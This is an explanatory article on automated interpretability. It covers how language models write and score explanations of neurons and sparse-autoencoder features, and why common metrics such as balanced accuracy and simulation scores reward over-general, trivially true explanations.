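# Trivially true explanations in automated interpretability

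## How do automated systems explain parts of a neural network?

Automated interpretability is the use of language models to write plain-language explanations of what the parts of a neural network respond to or do. It belongs to interpretability research, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Training sets millions or billions of numbers inside a network, so people can build one that works without knowing what each part contributes. Researchers used to find out by reading the inputs that activated a part and writing down what those inputs had in common. This is slow, and even GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, has 307,200 neurons of the kind researchers usually examine. Newer methods divide a network into millions of pieces. Since 2023, language models have therefore taken over much of the reading and writing.

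A second model can grade the explanations, so the process runs with little human attention. Some explanations are true and earn good grades, but are so general or obvious that a reader learns nothing new about the network from them. How this can happen depends on the explaining model's input and the grading model's task.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called the activation vector. A neuron is one position in this list, and its activation on a token is the number at that position. When the number is well above zero, researchers say that the neuron fires, or activates.

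Many neurons are hard to explain individually because no short sentence covers everything they respond to. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. They suspect that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own combination of several neurons. If so, automated systems need to explain directions, meaning combinations of neurons in fixed proportions.

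Suppose a layer had only two neurons, with activations of 3 and 4 on the word "stop" in "don't stop". Each neuron also fires in unrelated places, so we can't infer much from either activation alone. But the pair (3, 4) is 5 times the direction (0.6, 0.8), so that direction has an activation of 5 on this token. If the direction appears whenever "stop" follows "don't" or "won't", and hardly ever otherwise, it is a much better candidate for a label than either neuron. A feature is any direction or unit like this with a single activation for each token, and a neuron is the simplest kind.

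Researchers find such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train to rewrite a model's activation vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, slightly simplified, the SAE approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, each f(x) is that feature's activation, and b is a constant. Training rewards the SAE for an accurate sum and penalizes it for large activations, which pushes most activations to zero on any given token. In the study's main example, the SAE decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that these included separate features for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements.

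Neurons are still useful units to explain, even though SAEs are available. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a model's MLP layers (the layers that process each token's vector separately) give as sparse a description as SAE features do. The same procedure can explain both neurons and SAE features, because it needs only one number per token.

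### From passages to a sentence

The procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, an OpenAI project by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023). It gives language models three roles, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*. The subject model is the network under study, here GPT-2 XL. The explainer writes a short description of what activates a neuron. The simulator uses that description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator.

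*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail how the OpenAI team generated explanations for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest single activations. They gave GPT-4 these excerpts as a column of tokens, each with its activation beside it, and had it complete a sentence about what the neuron responds to.

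Lee and colleagues thought the column format wasteful and hard to follow. They showed the explainer ordinary text instead, with a list of the strongly activating tokens underneath, which cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 the format made no significant difference. (The scores are correlations, so even the better figure is low. Most neurons got poor explanations either way.)

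Most later work uses the version that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* and released as an open-source library called Delphi. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, call it the current standard for labelling SAE features. Delphi runs about 10 million tokens of web text through the subject model and its SAE and records where each feature fires. To explain a feature, it selects 40 passages of 32 tokens, marks the activating tokens, lists how strongly each one activates the feature, and asks the explainer for a concise description of the pattern. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, as the explainer.

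One feature fired in passages such as "want to quickly circle back", "were forced to retreat" and "The term 'regression' was". The explainer attributed this to prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return or reversal. In this one-shot pipeline, the explainer receives one batch of evidence, writes one sentence, and cannot check it.

The explanation depends heavily on which passages go into the batch. The OpenAI team used the passages with the strongest activations. Delphi can instead sample across the feature's whole range, including weak activations, and Paulo and colleagues found that this usually raises scores. For one feature, the strongest passages produced an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range showed that the feature also fires on "buff" and on the television character Buffy, and accuracy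 in one of their tests rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Wider sampling can also lower accuracy. For another feature, the strongest passages were clearly about food, often leftovers, but a sample from the whole range led the explainer to write vaguely about tokens near prepositions and articles. Accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.54, barely better than guessing.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Every score in common use is based on the idea that a good explanation should let another language model, the scorer, predict where a feature fires without having seen the feature. The tests differ in what the scorer has to predict.

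In simulation, the test that Bills and colleagues introduced, the scorer reads an explanation and a new passage and predicts an activation for every token. Paulo and colleagues give the case of a feature whose explanation mentions logical operators and conjunctions, including words that add something. Given the phrase "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation and construction costs", the scorer should predict a high activation on "plus" and zero elsewhere, and it did. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the real ones a over all the test tokens:

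simulation score = covariance(p, a) / (standard deviation of p × standard deviation of a)

A score of 1 means the simulated and real activations rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Because most neurons rarely fire, a random sample of text contains few activations to predict. The OpenAI team therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random passages, which became the usual choice. In a more demanding test, they also replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones inside GPT-2 XL and measured how much the model's output changed. According to Atkinson and Feucht, that test took too much computation for routine use, so correlation served as a proxy for it.

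Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to deal with every token separately. Detection takes much less, since the scorer only judges whether a passage as a whole activates the feature. In Delphi, the scorer judges five passages at a time, in shuffled order, and returns a 1 or 0 for each. Its instructions contain a worked example in which the explanation is about positions in American football, specifically the tight end. The correct answer is 1 for "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski had his boss" and 0 for a fragment about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

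Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. The scorer is again given a passage and an explanation, but now some tokens are marked, and it must label the marks as correctly placed (1) or not (0). With "tight end" marked in the Gronkowski passage, the right answer is 1. In another passage, about the coaches of offensive lines, "about" and "men" are marked, and the right answer is 0. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, explained that it made the incorrect examples at that time by taking passages in which the feature fires and moving the marks to randomly chosen tokens on which it does not.

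Paulo and colleagues put the cost of scoring explanations for 100,000 features, with Llama 70B as the scorer, at $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and about $3,600 for the cheaper of two ways of running simulation. The tests measure partly different things. Across 800 explanations, simulation scores had a correlation of 0.74 with fuzzing scores but only 0.46 with detection scores. This makes sense because an explanation may identify the right tokens but miss the context they need, and detection is more likely to expose that mistake. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test.

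### Recall, precision and balanced accuracy

Detection and fuzzing treat an explanation as a classifier that sorts inputs into those that activate the feature and those that do not. An explanation can fail by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI illustrates this with a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers every activating passage but also many that do not activate the feature. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it covers only activating passages but misses all the cases with "won't".

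Two standard measures keep these failures apart. Recall is the share of activating inputs that the explanation covers, and precision is the share of covered inputs that activate the feature. Call an activating input a hit if the explanation covers it and a miss if it does not. Call a non-activating input a false alarm if the explanation covers it and a correct rejection if it does not. Then

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

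precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

In practice the scorer decides what an explanation covers, so both measures also depend on how well the scorer applies it.

EleutherAI's 2024 detection test used 50 activating passages for each feature and 20 random ones that did not activate it. Say that the scorer, going by some explanation, answers yes to 45 of the 50 and to 4 of the 20. Recall is 45/50, or 0.90, and precision is 45/49, or about 0.92. The share of correct answers overall would be a poor summary, because a scorer that answered yes to everything would be right 50 times out of 70, or 71% of the time, without having told any passage from any other. Balanced accuracy removes that advantage by averaging the success rates on the two groups:

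balanced accuracy = ½ × [hits / (hits + misses) + correct rejections / (correct rejections + false alarms)]

The explanation in the example scores ½ × (0.90 + 0.80) = 0.85, while a scorer that always outputs "yes" gets 0.50, the same as random guessing. Paulo and colleagues ran their pipeline on an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 9B model and scored the explanations on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. The median explanation scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection.

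People also rated how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages, on a four-point scale from unrelated to a full description of the activating tokens. Fuzzing scores matched these ratings best, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is decent evidence that the scores reflect how well an explanation fits, but the raters did not have to say whether they had learned anything from it.

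### Agents and verbalizers

Other systems use an interpretability agent, a language model that chooses and runs its own experiments on a network before it writes an explanation, rather than relying on a single batch of evidence. MAIA, an agent for vision models, was an early example. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) describes an agent that works in rounds. In each round, it reads the latest results, lists three to five hypotheses that would explain them, and requests the next experiments, such as replacing a component's output with its value on a different prompt. The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and about 14 experiments and other tool calls per component.

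In one example from Parkhamchuk and Payne, an agent studied a feature that seemed to respond to the word "video". The agent tested this by writing sentences about music videos, but the feature did not fire, so the agent concluded that it concerned recorded evidence. *SAGE* (2026) presents a similar agent, which writes several rival explanations of an SAE feature and tests each one. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) adds a second agent that searches for features worth explaining.

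Experiments also help with features that are easier to understand from their effects than from what activates them. EleutherAI found one that activates on a mix of function words and punctuation marks with no obvious pattern, but it makes words like "she" and "her" more likely to come next. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore explains both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output.

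A verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. It receives those activations as part of its input, rather than a collection of passages to compare. Its description usually concerns the activation vector at one point in one text, whereas a Delphi explanation concerns one feature across many texts. Some verbalizers, such as the activation oracles that Anthropic has described, answer questions. Others write free descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents verbalizers of this kind, with a second model that has to rebuild the activations from the description alone.

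Verbalizers can also be tested by prediction, but there have been doubts about what such tests measure since the method began. In a summary of the 2023 project under the same title, OpenAI counted more than 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, and remarked that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". The project's list of contributions credits team member Leo Gao with first noticing that explanations were overly broad. If explanations of dull neurons can score that well, and broad explanations can pass, a good score may not show how much an explanation tells the reader.

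## What makes an explanation trivially true?

An explanation of a feature or component is trivially true for a particular reader when it is correct but the reader learns nothing about the feature or component from it. To apply this definition, we have to specify what the reader already knew and which other explanations they thought possible. For example, "This neuron responds to animals" is informative to a reader who thought the neuron might respond to anything, but not to one who has shown the network only pictures of animals.

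"Correct" also needs clarifying, because many explanations are labels rather than full sentences. The label "animals" could mean that a neuron fires only on animals, or that it fires on all animals and on nothing else. If one animal doesn't activate the neuron, the stricter claim is false, but the weaker one can still be true. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) holds labels to the stricter claim, because an explanation should separate the inputs that activate a neuron from those that do not. By that standard, an overly general label is a bad description. But people who read a label next to a few activating examples can check only the weaker claim, so an overly general label can seem true to them. The definition therefore counts an explanation as true if it fits the inputs on which the feature fires.

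The idea that explanations depend on who receives them is older than automated interpretability. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) define a causal explanation, roughly, as something that the person asking does not know for certain, but that would be a cause of the event if it were true. An explanation for one person may therefore not be an explanation for another. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) adds a speaker to their account and models explanation as an exchange between that speaker and an uncertain listener. The one-shot pipeline has a speaker but no definite listener, because the explainer has no information about who will read its sentence or what they already know.

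Whether an explanation is trivial depends as much on the alternatives being considered as on the reader. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed the labels that experts had written for 722 SAE features in two language models. There were only 235 different labels, and 101 features shared the label "plural nouns". That label helps a reader who wonders whether a feature concerns plurals, legal language or DNA, but it is trivial for one who already knows that all 101 features concern plural nouns and wants to know how they differ. The experts' notes mention some differences: some of these features fired in algebra, some in scientific text and some in several languages. Across all 722 features, a label left a reader with the equivalent of about seven equally likely features to choose between. Some of this overlap may be harmless, because the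 101 features came from 18 layers, and features in different layers could well respond to the same words.

### How much a statement rules out

The philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, proposed a way to measure how informative a statement is. Their idea was that a statement is informative to the extent that it rules things out. List every way the world could be, give each a probability, and let p(s) be the total probability of the cases in which the statement s is true. The content of s is then

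cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

They illustrate this with a census of three people, each of whom is male or female and young or old, which makes 64 possible results. If all results are equally likely, "The first person is female" has a content of 0.5, because it is true in 32 of them. "The first person is a young man and the second a young woman" is true in only 4, so its content is about 0.94. "The first person is male or not male" is true in all 64, so its content is 0.

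The same arithmetic works for neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on pets, and six test pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Before anyone runs the test, the neuron might fire or stay silent on each picture, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. Suppose that a reader finds them all equally likely. Each of these statements about the neuron is true:

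| Statement | Patterns it leaves open | Content |
|---|---|---|
| It fires only on animals | 64 | 0 |
| It fires only on mammals | 32 | 0.5 |
| It fires only on pets | 8 | 0.875 |
| It fires on all the pets and nothing else | 1 | 0.984 |

"It fires only on animals" has no content here because every picture shows an animal. If we add two pictures of cars, there are 256 possible patterns and the same statement is consistent with only 64 of them, so its content rises to 0.75. A literal tautology, such as "it fires only on animals or non-animals", would still have content 0. A tautology is the limiting case of a trivial explanation because it is empty for every reader and every set of alternatives, while other trivial explanations are empty only for some readers or some sets.

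To bring in the reader, Carnap and Bar-Hillel define the content of s relative to some prior knowledge k:

cont(s given k) = cont(k and s) − cont(k)

An explanation is trivially true for a reader if it is true and its content relative to what they know is zero or close to it. The relative content is 0 whenever what the reader knows (k) already implies the explanation (s). For example, someone who already knows that the neuron fires only on pets learns nothing from "it fires only on mammals", because the relative content is 0.875 − 0.875 = 0.

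This measure is idealised because it treats all patterns as equally likely. Real readers expect a neuron that fires on one dog to fire on the other, and later formulas use the reader's own expectations instead. Carnap and Bar-Hillel also had in mind an "ideal" receiver who knows every logical consequence of what they know. For this receiver, 17 × 19 = 323 contains no information, though it would be news to most people. Carnap and Bar-Hillel acknowledged this and treated the information a sentence gives to an actual person as a separate subject. Explanations of neural networks are for actual people, so an explanation that follows from what a reader knows may still be worth writing down if the reader would not have worked it out.

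### Six kinds of trivial explanation

Researchers have no settled name for this failure. They describe concepts as too generic, and explanations as vague, overly broad or vacuous. Published lists of failures don't give it its own category either. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts SAE features into five categories: one for well-explained features, two for faults in the SAE, and two for explanations that miss a shared surface pattern or a shared context. An overly general label could fall into the "missed context" category, or it could pass as a good explanation because it fits what the activating examples have in common. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, found fault with 19 of 50 Delphi explanations and grouped the overly broad ones with the overly narrow ones. The six kinds below are a working division rather than an established taxonomy,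 and an explanation can belong to more than one.

Some explanations are true of every input. For example, "activates on tokens in a passage of text" fits any feature of any language model. Explainers rarely write anything this empty, but Delphi's explainer came close when it described the food feature as "tokens near prepositions and articles", which appear in almost every English sentence. These explanations are the easiest to catch, because a scorer that follows one marks every passage as a match and does no better than chance.

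Over-general explanations cover the activating inputs and many others besides, like "animals" for the pets neuron. They are harder to notice because they do rule some inputs out. A reader learns that the neuron does not respond to cars, but may not realise how much is missing. An over-general explanation is strictly trivial only for readers who could already place the feature in the broad class. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, expect this failure to become more severe as SAEs grow, because their features become more specific. The human test in *SAEExplainer* (2026) can expose it. Annotators read an explanation and two texts with similar meanings, then picked the one that activated the feature. An over-general explanation would fit both texts, so annotators would have to guess. With the best method's explanations, three annotators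 picked correctly for an average of 43.67 features out of 50.

An explanation may also just restate the examples or the input. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) studies rationales, the short texts that people or language models write to justify an answer, and calls a rationale vacuous if it only combines the question and the answer into a sentence. For example, if the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is that mushrooms keep fresh in the refrigerator, which gives no reason for the answer. According to *RORA* (2024), a rationale like this can get a very high score for informativeness because it contains the answer that the evaluating model has to predict.

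Explanations of features can do something similar by listing the tokens in the examples. Parkhamchuk and Payne found an 89-word explanation that listed days of the week and time expressions, when the pattern was "temporal information in formal event announcements". A reader who had seen the examples would learn nothing from the list, though other readers might learn a little. Verbalizers can have the same problem when they repeat the text that produced the activations.

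Other explanations are too vague to refute. Suppose an explainer writes that a feature "reflects nuanced contextual significance". It is unclear which passages fit this description, so it is true only in the weak sense that nothing contradicts it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's internals must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and this one is neither falsifiable nor predictive. Hedges can also make a clear explanation hard to refute. "Mostly plural nouns" can be true despite many exceptions unless someone says how many "mostly" allows. But a hedge can also be an honest sign that a short label does not quite fit. In the data that McCann reanalysed, experts added notes to 70 labels, and 39 of these notes contained words like "mainly" or "sometimes" for this reason.

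Some explanations can be guessed without examining the component. Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on circuits that researchers had already explained in published work. A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task. In one task, the subject model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When asked about the circuit for this task, Claude Opus 4.1 listed its components and their roles from memory, without running any experiments. In another task, the subject model has to keep track of which object is in which box. Claude did not mention any published findings about this task, but it guessed an algorithm similar to the published one.

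An explanation guessed from the task is a better example of triviality than a recalled finding. If the task itself suggests that some component must look up what is in the box, readers who know the task learn little when an agent reports such a component. A recalled finding may be new to a reader, even if the agent did nothing to establish it.

Finally, some explanations would be true of any network fed the same data. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ordinary language models and on versions with random weights, and the explanations of the SAE features often scored about equally well. A random network still processes text, and some of its features fire on particular words. "Fires on the word 'because'" could be a precise and true explanation of such a feature, but it would be of no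 use to a reader who wants to know what a network learned in training. However, similar average scores do not mean that any given explanation would be true of both networks, so researchers have to check this for each feature.

Each kind has a simple test:

| Kind | Test |
|---|---|
| True of every input | Can anyone name an input that does not fit the explanation? |
| Over-general | Can a reader use it to tell an activating passage from a similar one that does not activate the feature? |
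| Restates the examples or the input | Does a reader who has seen the examples or the input learn anything more? |
| Too vague to refute | Could two people agree on a result that would prove it wrong? |
| Guessable without examining the component | Does someone who knows only the model and the task write much the same thing? |
| True of any network fed the same data | Does it fit a feature of an untrained network equally well? |

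### False, confabulated, too narrow and unfaithful explanations

An explanation with high content is not necessarily good. By Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, a contradiction has the maximum content of 1 because it rules out every case, and they called such a sentence "too informative to be true". The philosopher Luciano Floridi later proposed a measure that gives both contradictions and tautologies a score of zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives the example of a caterer who will have exactly 200 guests. The caterer would much rather hear "There will be 201 guests", which is false, than "there will be between 100 and 200", which is true. Similarly, a slightly false explanation of a feature may be more useful than a trivially true one.

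It is sometimes hard to tell whether an explanation is false or over-general. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a plainly false one, in which Delphi attributed a feature to the preposition "on" when it responds to nouns related to television. Delphi explained another feature as detecting "short substrings", when it fires on tokens ending in "u". Parkhamchuk and Payne count this as a factual error, but such tokens are often short substrings, so it would also be reasonable to call the explanation over-general.

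Confabulated explanations contain specific claims that the evidence does not support. For example, a feature might fire on "stop" after "don't", and the explainer might add that the speaker is pleading with a lover. This addition is not trivial, because it rules out many possibilities, and it might even be true, but nothing in the passages supports it. An explainer that tries to avoid generalities can easily confabulate instead.

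An explanation can also be too narrow, so that it misses some of the inputs that activate the neuron. For the pets neuron, "dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of only 0.67, while the over-general "animal" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) notes that overly broad descriptions score badly when an evaluating model has to write new activating examples from them, while overly narrow ones score badly in detection and fuzzing.

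An explanation can be trivial and still be entirely faithful. Unfaithful explanations misrepresent what a component does in the network's computation, even if they describe its inputs well. For example, one feature that Parkhamchuk and Payne studied anticipates that the next token will relate to applications, but Delphi described only the text on which the feature fires. A reader who took that description as an account of the feature's role would be misled.

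### Hard cases

Some features fire on a single word. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes one whose strongest activations consistently fall on "forever", in varied contexts. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, labels it "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The label "forever" fits the evidence better, because Neuronpedia's label would also cover "permanent" and "immortal". Although "forever" looks less insightful, it is still informative. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's second measure, log₂(1/p), expresses information in bits. If a reader knew only that the feature responded to one token in a vocabulary of 50,000, and thought each equally likely, the label would provide log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits.

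So an explanation can be obvious once we have seen the examples and still be impossible to guess beforehand. Another feature in the same study fires on "gu" at the start of unrelated words such as "guarana", "Gucci" and "Guillaume". Delphi gives yet another feature an equally plain label, "the phrase 'so far'". These labels are trivial only for certain readers. Someone who has just read the activating passages does not need them, and someone who wants to know what training added may not learn much from them either, because Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks tend to fire on one or a few tokens.

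An accurate description of where a feature fires can cover nearly all text without being trivially true. "It fires only on text" is trivially true because it holds for every feature in a language model. "It fires on almost all text" is surprising, since most SAE features are silent on most tokens, and it would be false of nearly all of them. Gao and colleagues remark that dense activation patterns are trivial to explain. In an SAE with 2,048 features, of which 512 were active at a time, many fired so often that simple explanations did well. Such explanations are good as far as they go, but they leave out why a feature fires more strongly on some tokens than on others. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that precision and recall miss this, because they only measure whether a feature fires.

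An explanation can also be obvious to an expert and new to a layman, because whether a fact is trivial depends on what the listener already knows. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors about a Mr. Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job but not about the dangers of asbestos needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer, while a doctor who already knows this needs to hear about the job.

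The same holds for a component that copies a name from earlier in a sentence. A specialist who has read about it learns nothing from a correct description, while a newcomer who understands the description may learn a lot. If the newcomer can't understand it, the description fails because it is too difficult, not because it is trivial. For a public catalogue of features, it makes sense to assume a reader who speaks the language and knows roughly how such models work, but who has not looked at the feature's examples.

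## Why do common scores reward explanations that are too general?

Common scores reward explanations that are too general because the tests rarely include inputs that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature. Most tests use randomly chosen non-activating passages, few of which fit the explanation at all.

The "stop" feature is based on a real case. According to Gao and colleagues, Bills and colleagues found a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that predicts activation on every "stop" gets a high simulation score. Gao and colleagues say this score depends disproportionately on recall. An invented version of the case with round numbers helps show why.

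### The word "stop" in 10,000 passages

Suppose that we have 10,000 passages and the feature fires on 100 of them. In 60 of these "stop" follows "don't", and in 40 it follows "can't". Another 900 passages contain "stop" in other contexts, such as "the bus stop". Suppose also that the scorer applies every explanation perfectly. (Real scorers don't, and *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes shortcuts in public test data that could inflate scores.)

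One more measure is useful here. The F1 score combines precision and recall into a single number that is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Four explanations then score as follows on the full set of passages:

| Explanation | Passages covered | Recall | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "can't" | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
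| the word "stop" | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.955 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.800 |
| any text | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.500 |

The explanation "the word 'stop'" has a balanced accuracy of 0.955, even though nine out of ten passages that fit it do not activate the feature. Balanced accuracy also ranks it above "'stop' after 'don't'", although it is wrong about 900 passages and the narrower explanation is wrong about only 40. F1 ranks the narrower explanation higher.

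Balanced accuracy is so forgiving because it divides the 900 false alarms by all 9,900 non-activating passages. For any explanation with perfect recall, it simplifies to

balanced accuracy = 1 − s/2

where s is the share of non-activating test passages that the explanation wrongly covers. For "the word 'stop'", s is 900/9,900, or about 0.09. For "any text", s is 1, so the score falls to 0.5, the same as guessing. Completely empty explanations therefore fail the test despite their perfect recall, while over-general ones pass because they correctly exclude most random text.

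Under the same formula, the score depends heavily on which test passages we choose. If we replace the random non-activating passages with 100 that all contain "stop", s becomes 1 and "the word 'stop'" also gets 0.5, even though neither the feature nor the explanation has changed.

### Random passages contain few counterexamples

Real tests use far fewer than 10,000 passages. If the 20 random passages in EleutherAI's 2024 detection test came from the invented example, fewer than two would contain "stop" on average, and about one test in seven would have no such passages. A test without them could not distinguish "the word 'stop'" from the correct explanation. Even in an average test, the broad explanation loses less than 0.05, which is easy to overlook when the median explanation in Paulo and colleagues' large run scored only 0.74 on detection.

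EleutherAI's original version of fuzzing was even less likely to expose the mistake, because it put the wrong marks on random tokens, which are hardly ever another "stop". A perfect scorer given the explanation that the feature fires on every "stop" would accept the correct marks and reject nearly all the wrong ones. EleutherAI suggested making the wrong examples harder, for instance by replacing the activating tokens with synonyms that do not activate the feature.

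Simulation has a similar problem when half the test passages come from the feature's strongest activations. Suppose the feature is either on or off. Over all 10,000 passages, the correlation between "contains 'stop'" and the feature's activation is only 0.30. If we take 25 activating passages and 25 random ones, only two or three should be false alarms, and the correlation rises to about 0.91.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* about the original OpenAI scores, which used five top-activating and five random passages. They imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong, but this can affect the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the error will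 go undetected 99.5% of the time.

They then tested the best-scoring explanations more fairly, using a sample of 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. To find activations that the explanation missed, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the explanation.

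Across these 300 explanations, precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. The simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a higher score did not mean a better explanation. The sample included only scores between 0.8 and 1, however, so this isn't a fair test of simulation scores in general. Over-generality was only part of the problem, since the explanations also missed half of the activating text. The recall test counted every activation above zero, including weak ones that a test built on top activations would leave out.

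These were GPT-4's explanations of neurons in a 2019 model, so the figures are weak evidence about current explainers. But the sampling has not changed much. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) still scores detection by comparing top-activating passages with random ones. It uses AUC, the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen activating passage as a better match than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting as half. When the scorer can only answer yes or no, AUC equals balanced accuracy, so "the word 'stop'" would again get 0.955.

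### Eighteen metrics and two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues tested for this weakness systematically. They showed that evaluation methods from 19 studies can be written in the same form. Each method compares two lists of numbers, one for how strongly a neuron responds to each input and one for whether the input fits the explanation. The methods differ mainly in the metric used to compare the lists, and the researchers tested 18 such metrics.

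Their example of the pets neuron, with its six pictures of animals, shows what can go wrong. Recall can't tell "animal" from "pet", and precision can't tell "dog" or "cat" from "pet". Only a metric that counts both kinds of error picks out the right answer. One such metric is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

IoU gives "pet" a score of 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33. It also doesn't count correct rejections, so adding test inputs that are easy to reject can't inflate it. If we add 94 pictures of cars to the six animals, the balanced accuracy of "animal" rises from 0.5 to 0.98, but its IoU stays at 0.5.

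Oikarinen and colleagues tested all 18 metrics by damaging the correct explanation of a neuron. In the Missing Labels test, they removed the label from a random half of the inputs that fit the explanation, which makes it too narrow. In the Extra Labels test, they added labels to random other inputs until twice as many fit, which makes it too general. A reliable metric should give the damaged version a lower score, so they counted the neurons for which the score fell by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The neurons came from vision and language models in eight settings, and the researchers repeated both tests on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if it detected the damage more than 90% of the time in every test.

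The results on real neurons for ten of the metrics were:

| Metric | Missing Labels (too narrow) | Extra Labels (too general) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Correlation, half the inputs from top activations | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
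| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only the last five passed. (AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the scorer becomes less strict.) Some of these five metrics are closely related. F1 and IoU always rank explanations in the same order, and correlation is cosine similarity after subtracting each list's average.

The two correlation rows are the most relevant to automated interpretability because they isolate the effect of sampling. With inputs drawn uniformly, correlation detected the extra labels for 99.9% of neurons. This fell to 60.3% when Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random, which is similar to the sampling used for the usual simulation score.

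Many human evaluations are even more lenient. Perhaps the most common kind shows people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and asks whether the explanation fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, which never detected the extra labels. This kind of evaluation is popular partly because nobody has to label the inputs that don't activate the neuron.

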